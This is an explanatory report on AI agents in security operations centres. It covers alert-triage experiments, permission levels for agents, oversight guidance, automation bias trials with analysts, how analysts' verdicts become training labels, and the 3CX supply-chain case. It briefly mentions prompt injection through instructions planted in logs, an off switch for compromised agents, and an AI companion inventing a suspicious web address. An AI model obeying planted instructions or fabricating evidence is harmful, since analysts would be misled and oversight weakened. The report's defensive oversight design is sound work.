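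The test simulated 12 weeks in a SOC with about 400 alerts an hour and one analyst, who had 48 minutes an hour for reviews. On UNSW-NB15, the system processed 99.7% of critical alerts and graded 97.7% of those correctly. A simpler rule, which deferred whenever fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed, reached 86.4%. The new system also deferred 37% fewer alerts.

The second data set was CIC-IDS2017, whose labelling faults were described earlier. The headline result is 100% accuracy on critical alerts, but this covers only the 348 of 553 that the system processed before the analyst's time ran out. The other 205 kept the classifiers' original grades. Jalalvand and colleagues assign these the classifiers' average accuracy of 62%, which would make accuracy across all 553 about 86%.

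Even 86% may be too high. The system sorts alerts by the classifiers' grade before the agent sees them, so a critical alert that the classifiers graded as normal goes to the back of the queue. On their own, the classifiers would have graded about 345 of the 553 correctly, which is close to the 348 processed. Most of those 348 may therefore have had the right grade already, while most of the 205 that were not processed may have needed correcting. The totals don't prove this, but if it is true, the system corrected almost no critical alerts on this data set.

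The use of a simulated analyst limits what both results show. Its answers were the data sets' own labels, so it never made the mistakes a real analyst might make when tired or swayed by the grade on the screen. It also took a fixed time for each grade, from one minute for a normal alert to 4.5 minutes for a critical one. The experiment therefore shows how well the agent can find the classifiers' mistakes when the analyst is always right. A real analyst's mistake would give the agent a misleading reward and set the wrong grade for every later alert that matches.

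### Levels of permission

A machine might do more than close alerts. In *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026) distinguish software that only reads data from software that isolates devices, disables accounts or deletes messages. They argue that reading has risks too, because a badly written query can expose private data, run up a large bill or mislead the analyst. They recommend having the AI propose queries, which ordinary software checks against approved templates and limits before running them.

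It makes sense to grant permission by alert type as well as by action, because a system that handles reported emails well may perform poorly on alerts about administrator accounts. The table below is one reasonable starting point, not a tested standard. "Ask" means a person must approve the action first.

| Alert type | Read | Recommend | Close | Contain reversibly | Act irreversibly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
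| Email reported by a user | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (quarantine the message) | Ask |
| Repeat of a known benign trigger, such as an approved scan | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the approval expires | Ask | Ask |
| Unfamiliar sign-in to an ordinary account | Yes | Yes | Only with evidence that explains it | Yes (require a new sign-in) | Ask |
| Administrator account or critical server | Yes | Yes | Ask | Ask | Ask |
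| New detection rule or unfamiliar technique | Yes | Yes | Ask | Ask | Ask |

The machine should close alerts from known benign triggers only when they match the expected activity at the expected times. If it closes every alert from the approved scanner's address, an intruder who takes over the scanner can attack from there without analysts seeing the alerts. The "Ask" cells resemble the fixed policy in Canale's pipeline, which sent the riskiest alerts to people regardless of the language model's output.

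The cost rule also applies to containment, with the cost of a needless interruption in place of c_F. Suppose failing to stop an intruder at once costs $10,000. Making an employee sign in again costs perhaps $1, so it is worth doing if the probability of an intruder is at least 0.01%, and it may be cheaper than asking an analyst. If disconnecting a payment server costs $50,000 in lost sales, the threshold rises to 83%. An action is reversible only if its effects are, and turning the server back on with one click does not recover the lost sales.

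De La Cruz and colleagues propose that evidence should build up in stages, from tests of the software itself to replays of past data, exercises with staged attacks, silent running and limited live use. They offer this as a design and don't claim to have shown that it works in production. Applied to the five levels, it might look like this:

| Permission | Evidence needed first | Reasons to withdraw it |
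|---|---|---|
| Read | Queries stay within limits on time, volume and sensitive data, even when logs contain planted instructions | A query breaks a limit, or the agent obeys text found in a log |
| Recommend | Good results on replayed attacks, including types held out from tuning | Analysts' rate of rejecting its advice changes sharply |
| Close | Silent running at this site, a measured miss rate for this alert type, and a working audit of closed alerts | A closed alert proves to be a real attack, the audits lapse, or the model or log format changes |
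| Contain reversibly | Staff have rehearsed undoing the action and timed it, and there is a cap on actions per hour | An undo fails, or a wrong action interrupts important work |
| Act irreversibly | No amount of testing replaces approval by a named person | Approvals become routine, with no sign that anyone reads the evidence |

Gathering the evidence to let a machine close alerts takes the most work. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses no more than 2% of real attacks, the usual limit, a team needs to test it on about 150 attacks without a miss. The commercial SOC described earlier saw about three incidents a month. At that rate, collecting 150 real incidents would take about four years, so most of the test cases will have to be replayed attacks.

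Withdrawing a permission should take much less evidence than granting it. One wrongly closed attack doesn't prove that the miss rate is above 2%, but going back to recommendations for a week only means more work for analysts.

### What official guidance asks for

The most relevant US guidance is still a draft. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) describes how organisations might apply the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) voluntary cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST published this preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. It has since renamed the project the Cyber SI Profile, for "super intelligence", and held working sessions on it in April and May 2026. The project page lists the comments as under review and has no later draft.

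For organisations that use AI in defence, Megas and colleagues recommend several forms of human oversight:

- Make a person responsible for what each AI system does, including automated blocking.
- Use human checks and confidence thresholds to decide whether an output is reliable enough to act on.
- Write human review into policy, so that people can catch false positives and missed attacks "before risk decisions are made".
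- Measure precision, recall and how often people override the system.
- Check that a fall in false positives has not brought more missed attacks.
- Decide in advance what will trigger a return to an earlier version.
- Be able to remove a compromised agent's autonomy quickly.

The draft gives each outcome one of three priorities. Assigning responsibility and setting policy are in the first group, defining rollback triggers is in the second, and containing incidents, which includes disabling an agent, is in the third. Megas and colleagues stress that being in the third group doesn't mean an outcome is low priority. A SOC that lets an agent close alerts or isolate machines should have a working off switch before the agent's first action, regardless of the draft's general ranking.

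None of these recommendations includes a number, so each SOC has to choose its own miss rate and thresholds. The phrase "risk decisions" is also ambiguous. If closing an alert counts as a risk decision, a person should review every closure, which rules out auto-closing. If only larger decisions count, a machine could close thousands of alerts a day under a policy that a person approved once.

A low override rate is no evidence about alerts the machine closed by itself, because people can override only the verdicts they see. To estimate recall, someone has to audit a sample of the closed alerts.

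## How analysts respond to a machine's verdict

Sending an alert to a person adds protection only if the person overrules the machine when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it, makes people less likely to do so. The opposite fault is disuse, in which people ignore a good tool, often because it has raised too many false alarms. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the goal as trust that matches the tool's reliability.

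Some evidence suggests that experts resist bad advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine earlier studies but not in four others. All four gave experts tasks that resembled their own work, while five of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake or knowledge. Training may help too. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public did an identification task with an AI adviser. On easy items, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60% lower than the public's. However, neither paper covers security analysts, and a trial that did include them found that bad advice had a large effect.

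### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested how Microsoft's agent for triaging reported emails affects the people who work with it. Bono works at Microsoft, so the company was testing its own product. The trial randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
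- The aware group (56) saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short explanation. The emails that the agent had called malicious came first.
- The blind group (59) saw emails in the same order as the aware group but didn't know that an agent had arranged them.

Each analyst judged 25 real emails, five of them malicious, using screenshots, message text, lists of links and safe copies of attachments. The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails Bono drew from, so Bono added two to each queue by giving one malicious email the verdict "not malicious" and one harmless email the verdict "malicious", both with explanations written to match. This gave the agent precision and recall of 80%, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's measurements on large samples. Bono told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were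 correct.

By Bono's calculation, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. The calculation treats the aware group as having read only the emails flagged as malicious, because the product closes the rest. It also assumes a perfect agent and a queue in which 12% of emails are malicious, as in the original 93. With the planted errors and 20% malicious emails, the figure was 3.1 times.

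Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the agent's ordering of the queue and 17% to its verdicts and explanations. If 12% of emails are malicious, an analyst who reads everything opens more than eight emails for each malicious one, but only one if a perfect agent puts the malicious emails first. Reordering saves this much time only if analysts stop after the flagged emails and leave the rest unread.

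One table in the paper gives the aware group an average of 2.8 seconds for malicious emails, 1.8 seconds for harmless ones and 50.5 seconds for all emails together. This is impossible, because the overall average must lie between the other two, so the percentages are safer to use. The aware group spent 53% more time than the control group on malicious emails and about the same time overall.

The planted errors show what happened when the agent was wrong. This table gives analysts' error rates for each kind of verdict:

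| Agent's verdict | Analysts' error | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Missed the attack | 12% | 18% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Raised a false alarm | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | Raised a false alarm | 14% | 35% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |

Only the last two differences are statistically significant. A correct "not malicious" verdict prevented many false alarms. But an incorrect "not malicious" verdict nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed the attack, from about 9 of 52 to about 26 of 56. A 95% confidence interval for that increase is about 12 to 46 percentage points.

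Bono found no significant effect from wrong "malicious" verdicts and concludes that analysts don't accept them without checking. The extra time analysts spent on malicious emails supports this. But the groups were small, so the true increase in false alarms could be as large as 25 points.

The trial's scoring may have encouraged analysts to accept "not malicious" verdicts. They earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, and their pay depended on both score and speed. Over a queue of 25, the aware group gave about four more correct answers than the control group on the emails rightly marked "not malicious", and about 0.3 fewer on the one wrongly marked. That is a net gain unless a missed attack is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. The scoring made it only four times as bad, so analysts who cared only about points should have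 relied on the agent. They might be more careful in a SOC where a missed attack is thousands of times as bad, but they might not, since real SOCs also reward speed.

The order of the emails may also have contributed. The aware group saw the wrongly cleared email late in the queue, surrounded by others marked "not malicious". The blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its results could help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but the paper doesn't report how often the blind group missed that email.

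### Should people review the harmless verdicts?

Bono concludes that analysts should not review emails the agent has judged "not malicious". Reviewing these verdicts takes a lot of time and, in Bono's view, adds little protection, because analysts usually agree with them. Under the trial's error rates, recall was 79% for the control group and 70% for analysts who reviewed only flagged emails, a difference that was not statistically significant.

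The problem with this policy is that nobody reviews the attacks the agent misses. Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict still caught 54% of the attacks, but they would catch none if nobody opened those emails. Recall is 70% because the agent flags 80% of the attacks and analysts confirm 88% of those. If the same analysts also reviewed the remaining emails, even with the misleading verdicts still on the screen, recall would rise to about 81%.

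The trial was small enough that it could easily have missed a real fall in recall, so the lack of a significant difference is weak reassurance. In stating the research question, Bono gave three percentage points as an example of an acceptable change. The estimated fall was nine points before adjusting for analysts' experience and four points after.

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 12% of them malicious, and the agent has 80% precision and recall. It would mark about 880 emails "not malicious", including 24 attacks. If analysts reviewed all 880 and saw the agent's verdicts, they would catch about 13 of the attacks, or one for every 68 emails they read. If they didn't see the verdicts and did as well as the control group, they would catch about 20, or one for every 44. By the cost rule, the extra review is worthwhile if missing a phishing email costs more than checking 44 to 68 emails.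 That seems likely for an email that could expose an administrator's password.

Bono's results therefore support hiding the agent's verdict more than they support skipping the review. A SOC without the staff to read all 880 emails could review a random sample with the verdicts hidden, which would also help it estimate how many attacks the agent closes.

### A trial that didn't plant errors

Another randomised trial studied longer investigations. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared analysts working with and without an agent from Dropzone AI. In July and August 2025, 148 people with varying security experience each investigated two simulated alerts. One concerned unauthorised access to cloud storage and the other a series of failed logins.

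In Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*, analysts with the AI agent averaged 58 minutes on the storage alert, compared with 105 for those without it, and 30 minutes on the login alert, compared with 78. They were 45% and 61% faster, respectively. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports that they were also more accurate, scoring 97% against 68% on the storage alert and 85% against 63% on the login alert. Analysts with the agent also covered more of the expected steps as they tired. Their completeness score fell by 16% from one alert to the next, compared with 29% for the manual group.

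Accuracy in the trial means recognising whether an alert needed further action. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) quotes the trial report as covering cases where people must "validate a malicious finding", which suggests that both alerts did need action. If so, an analyst who escalated everything would have scored 100%, and the trial would show that the agent helps analysts recognise real attacks, but not whether it helps them dismiss harmless alerts.

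The Alliance's accounts of the trial also mention no planted errors and no results for cases where the agent was wrong. Without such cases, the trial can't measure automation bias. Virtualization Review still interprets the results as a sign of real efficiency "rather than overreliance on automation", because analysts with the agent were no more confident than those working manually. Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, but the manual group got about a third of its answers wrong, so analysts' confidence is weak evidence that they are right.

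The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) describes Dropzone AI as a member that supports the project but has no influence on the research, while Dropzone AI says it commissioned the study. Dropzone AI had an interest in a good result, as Microsoft did in its own trial. The main difference is that Bono planted errors in the Microsoft trial and published the damage they did.

### An AI companion in a university SOC

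Neither trial shows how analysts use such a tool over months of ordinary work. The best evidence on this comes from Banstola and colleagues, who built an agent for a large university's SOC. Two researchers worked shifts there as tier 1 analysts during a 14-month field study. For the last four months, the team offered the agent to analysts with at least six months' experience, who could choose whether to use it. Six analysts used it on the study's 108 tickets (the SOC's records of alerts), but three of them accounted for 100 of those tickets.

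Analysts hardly used the companion at first. It reported its search results as text, which was correct, but they wouldn't rely on it. One analyst repeated every search by hand. The researchers noticed that analysts always attached screenshots from the security tools to their own reports, so they made the companion do the same. The companion handled only three of the study's tickets in more than four weeks before the change and 105 in the nine weeks after it. In the last four weeks of the deployment, analysts used it on 48% of the SOC's tickets.

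The screenshots gave analysts a quick way to check the evidence. A language model can invent a search result that looks just like a real one. The companion's screenshots came from ordinary software that opened the source's web page, and the model could not produce or alter them.

Analysts could also edit the companion's prompt, the standing instructions that set the order of its searches and the layout of its report. Banstola and colleagues measured how much of each draft remained in the analyst's final report. The median was 98% for tickets where analysts used their own prompt and 70% where they used the original. Analysts who wrote their own prompt may already have liked the companion more, so the prompts probably don't explain the whole gap.

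Overall, analysts reused all or part of the companion's text on 98 of the 108 tickets, or 91%. They kept its verdict on only 72, or 67%. The paper's counts imply this breakdown:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst kept it | Analyst chose a less serious verdict | Analyst chose a more serious verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | – | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | – |

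Analysts used local knowledge to make many of these changes. Of the 26 "uncertain" tickets that they closed as benign, 15 came from a rule about a tunnelling service that can hide traffic. Analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels on their own devices, but none of the companion's tools provided that information.

Banstola and colleagues take the changes as a sign that analysts did not trust the companion blindly. That is a fair reading for its "malicious" and "uncertain" verdicts. But analysts never overturned any of its 38 "benign" verdicts, and the verdicts that misled analysts in Microsoft's trial were wrong "benign" ones. All 38 may have been correct, though the study had no way to check.

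The 91% reuse rate doesn't prove correctness either. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, and Banstola and colleagues say the analysts can't serve as independent judges because they had read the companion's reasoning. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the companion. In one case, the companion named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it came from. Analysts sent the companion a follow-up message on just 17 of the 108 tickets, so they might have missed other made-up details.

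Banstola and colleagues estimate that the three main users saved 30% to 50% of their time. One closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes, having earlier estimated 15 minutes by hand. Another took 9.9 minutes, against an estimate of 10 to 20. The third took 20.6 minutes, against estimates of 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. Nobody timed comparable tickets without the companion. The measured times include interruptions, so they may understate the saving.

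### What analysts ask a language model

Analysts seem to want evidence more than verdicts. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The most common task was understanding or writing commands, at 31% of questions, and another 22% asked for help with writing. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer to decide for themselves, and recommend that tools show evidence without a verdict by default.

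Most of the 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports but rejected them for detection and incident analysis. Over-reliance on the models was a central concern.

The 4% figure has other possible explanations. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it often lacked the facts needed for a verdict. Analysts could also receive something close to a verdict without asking for one, because when they asked what a command did, GPT-4 often inferred the intent behind it and pointed out suspicious behaviour.

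Singh and colleagues did not measure whether GPT-4's answers or the analysts' decisions were correct, but their records suggest that analysts differ in how they react to the model's mistakes. One analyst stopped using it after two wrong answers in a row, while two others kept using it for months despite apparent errors. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the project, says the researchers plan a longer study using two years of data.

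### Judging before seeing the verdict

Cognitive forcing measures make people think before they accept advice. The simplest is to ask people for their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that these measures reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did. They helped people who enjoy demanding thought the most, so they may be least effective for the analysts who most need help.

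*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) points out that users in the 2021 experiment gave the lowest ratings to the measures that worked best. A SOC that chooses its screens based on analysts' preferences could easily choose the least safe one.

Even people who have committed to an answer can change it after seeing a machine's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. These harmful switches made up 7% of all assessments, but the rate must have been higher when the AI was wrong, since the total includes many assessments in which it was right. Time pressure didn't make harmful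 switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

None of these studies tested the method on security analysts. The closest comparison is Microsoft's control group, which never saw a verdict. It missed 17% of the wrongly cleared emails, which suggests that independent judgement is worth protecting. But an analyst who judges first has to do the whole triage herself, which removes most of the time saving. It makes sense to reserve the method for high-risk alerts and a random sample of the rest.

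### Explanations that are quick to check

An explanation can make over-reliance worse if it only makes the machine sound convincing. According to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations help when checking the machine's answer is much easier than doing the task alone. The companion's screenshots allow this kind of easy check, but Banstola and colleagues tested whether the screenshots led analysts to use the tool, not whether they helped analysts catch its mistakes.

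How easily analysts can check an explanation may also account for part of the pattern in Microsoft's trial. A sample explanation for a malicious email mentions a fake document notice with a link to an unrelated website, which an analyst can confirm in seconds. The sample for a harmless email states that the analysis found no evidence of phishing, which an analyst can check only by searching the whole email again. Bono did not test this idea, but it suggests that an agent should support a harmless verdict with positive evidence, such as a matching purchase order, and list the searches it ran.

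Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, did test explanations on security analysts, though only 12 of them, along with 12 graduate students. Each person triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation:

| Explanation | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
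| What would have changed the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence bar, with the reasoning one click away | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Written reasoning alone was the fastest to use, but novices tended to trust it too much, which matters because junior analysts often handle triage. The two most accurate explanation styles did not differ significantly. Rajhans, who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the resulting design advice preliminary. The study had no group without explanations and did not separately report results for cases where the machine's advice was wrong, so the best style for ordinary alerts may not be the best for catching the machine's mistakes.

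Analysts in a working SOC rarely used an explanation tool studied by Nyre-Yu and colleagues, and the tool did not make them more accurate. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) cite this study in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*.

### Planted test cases

A SOC can copy Bono's method by occasionally placing a replayed attack in the queue with a wrong "harmless" verdict and recording whether the analyst catches it. This directly measures how often analysts accept a wrong verdict, which override rates and satisfaction surveys don't. The explanation given for the verdict has to be as plausible as a real one, and someone has to remove the case before anyone acts on it or uses it as training data.

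A few test cases can give only a rough estimate of how often analysts miss them. If analysts missed 14 of 30, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 64%. That is enough to show a serious problem, but not to compare two analysts fairly. If a manager used the results to rank staff, analysts would also have a reason to spend their time looking for the tests.

Bono's trial shows that researchers can measure automation bias in security analysts by planting wrong verdicts. It is unknown whether doing this regularly would also reduce the bias. Analysts who know that some verdicts are deliberately wrong might check more carefully, or might stop trusting a useful tool.

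### Practising without the machine

All these measures assume that analysts can still investigate an alert by themselves. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a work on medical training, defines deskilling as losing a skill because an AI now does the task. Each decision to delegate may be sensible, but the skill fades as those decisions add up. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which reviews evidence from several fields, adds that newcomers may never acquire the skill.

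*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) traces this concern to Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge observed that the people supervising automated plants had often run them by hand, and that later generations couldn't be expected to have the same skills. The university SOC study similarly relied on analysts who had learned to work tickets without the companion. The researchers offered it only to analysts whom the SOC's managers judged to be experienced, because they would be more likely to notice its mistakes. By the end of the study, one of them said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

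The obvious remedy is to bring back the practice that the machine displaced, as *AI as Teammate* recommends. A SOC could have every analyst work one shift a week without the machine's verdicts, and have new staff triage by hand for their first few months. Exercises can cover attacks too rare to come up on an ordinary shift. *Toss If Perishable* (2026), an ethnographic study of scenario-based training for SOC analysts, distinguishes skill with particular tools, which analysts can lose when they stop using those tools, from general problem-solving skill, which is meant to last.

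None of these works measured how much unaided practice an analyst needs, or compared SOCs that require it with SOCs that don't, so one shift a week is a guess. A SOC can check whether it is enough by replaying the same kind of attacks every few months and seeing whether analysts still find them without the machine.

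## Recording analysts' verdicts so that they can be learned from

When an analyst closes an alert, her verdict often becomes a label for training or testing a model. The label should describe what happened, but her verdict also depends on what the organisation tolerates and how long she could spend on the alert. Many systems store all of this as one word.

Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, observed five junior analysts at a commercial SOC thinking aloud during 400 investigations. The analysts could either escalate an alert as an attack or dismiss it as "no attack". The "no attack" verdict covered false positives, harmless scans, minor policy breaches and failed attacks on internet-facing machines, which have little in common except that the SOC didn't want to spend more time on them. In 24 investigations, analysts dismissed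 the alert because a web server had returned a 404 error, meaning that the requested page did not exist. That is a reasonable basis for closing an alert, but a model can't learn from it whether the request was hostile.

Analysts also relied on memory. They often remarked that an alert was common, but Kersten and colleagues saw only one case in which an analyst checked how often it had fired before. The stored data doesn't show whether a verdict was based on habit or evidence.

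### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested whether analysts know why their verdicts are right. Twelve full-time analysts reviewed six cases from their own SOC, all a few weeks old. They had 30 minutes and their usual tools, but no AI. For each case, they had to decide whether the alarm was true or false and explain why in writing. The correct answers came from the SOC's incident records and its database of machines.

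| Case | Correct answer | Right decisions, out of 12 | Valid explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic, allowed by a firewall rule | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to an attacker's server | True alarm | 9 | 5 |
| Windows testing its internet connection | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated messages on unstable Wi-Fi | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
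| Malicious script, quarantined | True alarm | 10 | 4 |

The analysts made the right decision in 60 of 72 cases, or 83%. They explained 57 of those 60 decisions, and only 22 of the explanations (39%) gave the actual cause. (The last column adds up to 23, so the paper must have counted one answer in two ways.)

A correct label can hide mistaken reasoning, as it did with the developers' traffic. Eleven analysts called the traffic a false alarm, but only one gave the correct reason, that the SOC had a rule allowing developers' tests. Another gave the reason as "download Ubuntu" (a free operating system), but this SOC's policy is to treat such downloads as true alarms because they can conceal malicious activity.

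Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted which analysts would explain their reasoning well. One analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning, while another who rated their own SOC skills as low gave several good explanations. But twelve people are too few to rule out a connection. None of them had been a SOC analyst for more than three years, so the study can't show how more experienced SOC analysts would do.

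The 39% may also understate what the analysts knew. They had about five minutes per case, which most found too short, and Moosmann and colleagues accept that some may have known the cause but expressed it badly. This is a reason not to judge the analysts harshly, but it doesn't make what they wrote more useful for training a model.

Even the answer key contains a doubtful label. The paper lists the Windows connection test as a false alarm, but a footnote says that the machine should never have produced such traffic, which would make the alarm true. If the footnote is right, nine decisions scored as correct were wrong, three scored as wrong were correct, and accuracy falls from 83% to 75%.

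A model trained only on these verdicts would receive mostly correct labels, but not the reasons behind them. The rule that explained the developers' traffic was not in the traffic logs, so the model might instead learn that the developers' network addresses are safe and keep closing alerts about them after an intruder had taken over a developer's computer.

Training a language model on the written reasons is riskier. Of the 57 reasons that accompanied correct verdicts, 35 were wrong or vague, so keeping only the reasons behind correct verdicts isn't a sufficient safeguard. Choosing the most experienced or confident analysts wouldn't reliably have improved the selection either. Unless somebody checks the reasons separately, the model will learn to attach bad explanations to correct verdicts, and analysts will then use those explanations to decide whether to trust it.

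### How customers came to dismiss the 3CX alarms

In the 3CX case of March 2023, several parties agreed on the wrong verdict. 3CX makes software for business phone and video calls and has more than 600,000 customers. According to MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025), attackers broke into the systems 3CX used to build its desktop app. 3CX then distributed their malware to its own customers in an app with a valid digital signature.

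From 22 March, SentinelOne (2023) saw a spike in detections that the app's behaviour had triggered, and its product quarantined the installers by default. Some correct alarms may have come earlier, since Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found that the company's software had blocked suspicious activity by the app at 127 customers between 9 and 30 March.

*3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* (Goodin, 2023) reports that on 22 March a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether anyone else was getting alerts about the company's app. 3CX uploaded the app to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus engines, and none flagged it. Nick Galea, the chief executive, said in CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack* that security products often flagged apps of this kind, so "we just left it at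 that". A second check a few days later gave the same result, according to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023).

Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms* quotes an exchange in which one customer suggested that 3CX ask SentinelOne directly, and the support team replied that there were too many antivirus companies to contact them all. Some customers decided that the detections were false positives and created exceptions, which let the app run.

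On 29 March, CrowdStrike (2023) reported that the signed app was contacting attackers' servers and installing more malware, and that in a few cases a person was controlling the infected machine. 3CX's *security incident update* dates the first third-party report to the same day, although customers had been posting about the alerts for a week. The next day, 3CX named the affected versions and told customers to uninstall them. By 31 March, CrowdStrike had analysed the installer and confirmed that it was malicious.

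An analyst who closed one of these alerts on 23 March could have cited the app's maker, a clean VirusTotal result from dozens of antivirus engines, a valid signature and the opinion of other customers. Much of this evidence came from a single scan, because 3CX was relying on the VirusTotal result, and so were customers who accepted 3CX's assurance. The scan was also a poor test of this alarm, because it examined the file, while SentinelOne's software had reacted to what the app did.

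Galea also argued that phone apps are often flagged, which was probably true. But this is an argument about the base rate, so it applies equally to every alert about a phone app, including a real one.

The case also shows that a file's label can change while the file stays the same. VirusTotal's engines found nothing around 22 March or a few days later, but by the end of the month the app had been confirmed as malicious. Watching the app for a few days might not have settled the question sooner, because, according to MITRE, the malware picked a random date one to four weeks ahead and stayed inactive until then.

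A pipeline that retrains weekly, like the Microsoft one described earlier, could have learned from a "false positive" verdict before anyone corrected it. Customers who had created exceptions might also have received no further alerts about the app, and so no new evidence that the label was wrong.

### A record that can be corrected

To make verdicts usable for training, a SOC should record what the analyst did separately from what she thinks happened, with her reasons for each. The format below is a suggestion, not a tested standard. The last column shows how an analyst at an imaginary 3CX customer might have filled it in.

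| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the analyst did, when, and how long she took | Closed on 23 March 2023 after 6 minutes; created an exception for the app |
| Outcome | Attack, attempt, benign trigger, false alarm or unknown | False alarm |
| Evidence seen | Each check, its result, and relevant checks not made | VirusTotal: nothing found. Signature: valid. Not checked: what the app did to cause the detection, or which servers it contacted |
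| Reason | The specific cause of the alert | "Clean on VirusTotal, and phone apps often get flagged" |
| Confidence | High, moderate or low, according to the evidence | Moderate: a credible source, but nothing independent to support it |
| Machine's verdict | What it was, and whether the analyst saw it before deciding | Malicious; seen |
| Policy in force | Any rule or approval that affected the decision | 3CX is on the list of approved software |
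| Later corrections | The new outcome, with date, author and evidence | 30 March, second analyst: attack. 3CX has confirmed that this version is compromised, and it ran here for a week |

If the analyst had left the installer in quarantine, the correction would have been "attempt", because the malware would never have run. The right outcome therefore depends on the analyst's action, and a record that omits the action would be hard to correct.

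Allowing "unknown" as an outcome matters most when the team is busy, because an analyst who runs out of time can close an alert without inventing a cause. Alerts marked "unknown" should not be labelled "harmless" in any training set.

For the evidence field, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, offer a useful checklist. They group what an analyst should collect into four kinds:

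- whether the alert is relevant to this site at all
- other alerts, including earlier ones of the same type
- the behaviour of the internal machine involved
- evidence of the attack itself, including whether it succeeded

In an experiment with ten analysts, following a process built on this list raised the odds of a correct classification by 167%. The SOC's tier 2 analyst helped design the process and supplied the reference answers, so some of the gain may just be closer agreement with that person. Still, the list includes things that analysts often overlook. In the 400 investigations described earlier, analysts almost always looked at the internal machine (97%) but considered each of the first two kinds in only about half of cases.

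A good reason should either show that the analyst understands why the alert arose or be useful to another analyst, which are the two tests that Moosmann and colleagues used. "Phone apps often get flagged" fails both, and a reviewer could have seen that on 23 March, long before anyone knew the verdict was wrong.

A confidence rating is more informative when it describes the evidence instead of the analyst's feelings. CrowdStrike, for example, requires good information from several sources for high confidence. Moderate confidence means the information is credible but not sufficiently corroborated, and low confidence means it is fragmentary or from an uncertain source.

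The policy field keeps an old label from misleading a model after the rules change. If the SOC in the study withdrew its rule for developers, the label "benign trigger" would still be correct for last month's traffic but wrong for identical traffic today. The record should also show whether the analyst saw the machine's verdict before giving her own, because a wrong machine verdict can sway hers, as happened in Microsoft's trial.

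The SOC should add corrections to the record without erasing the original verdict. It can then reconstruct what its analysts believed on any given date, which it needs for a fair test that splits data by time. Each record should also include the file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. CrowdStrike published hashes for the compromised 3CX installers, and a SOC could use those to find every verdict on the same files in one search and then correct them.

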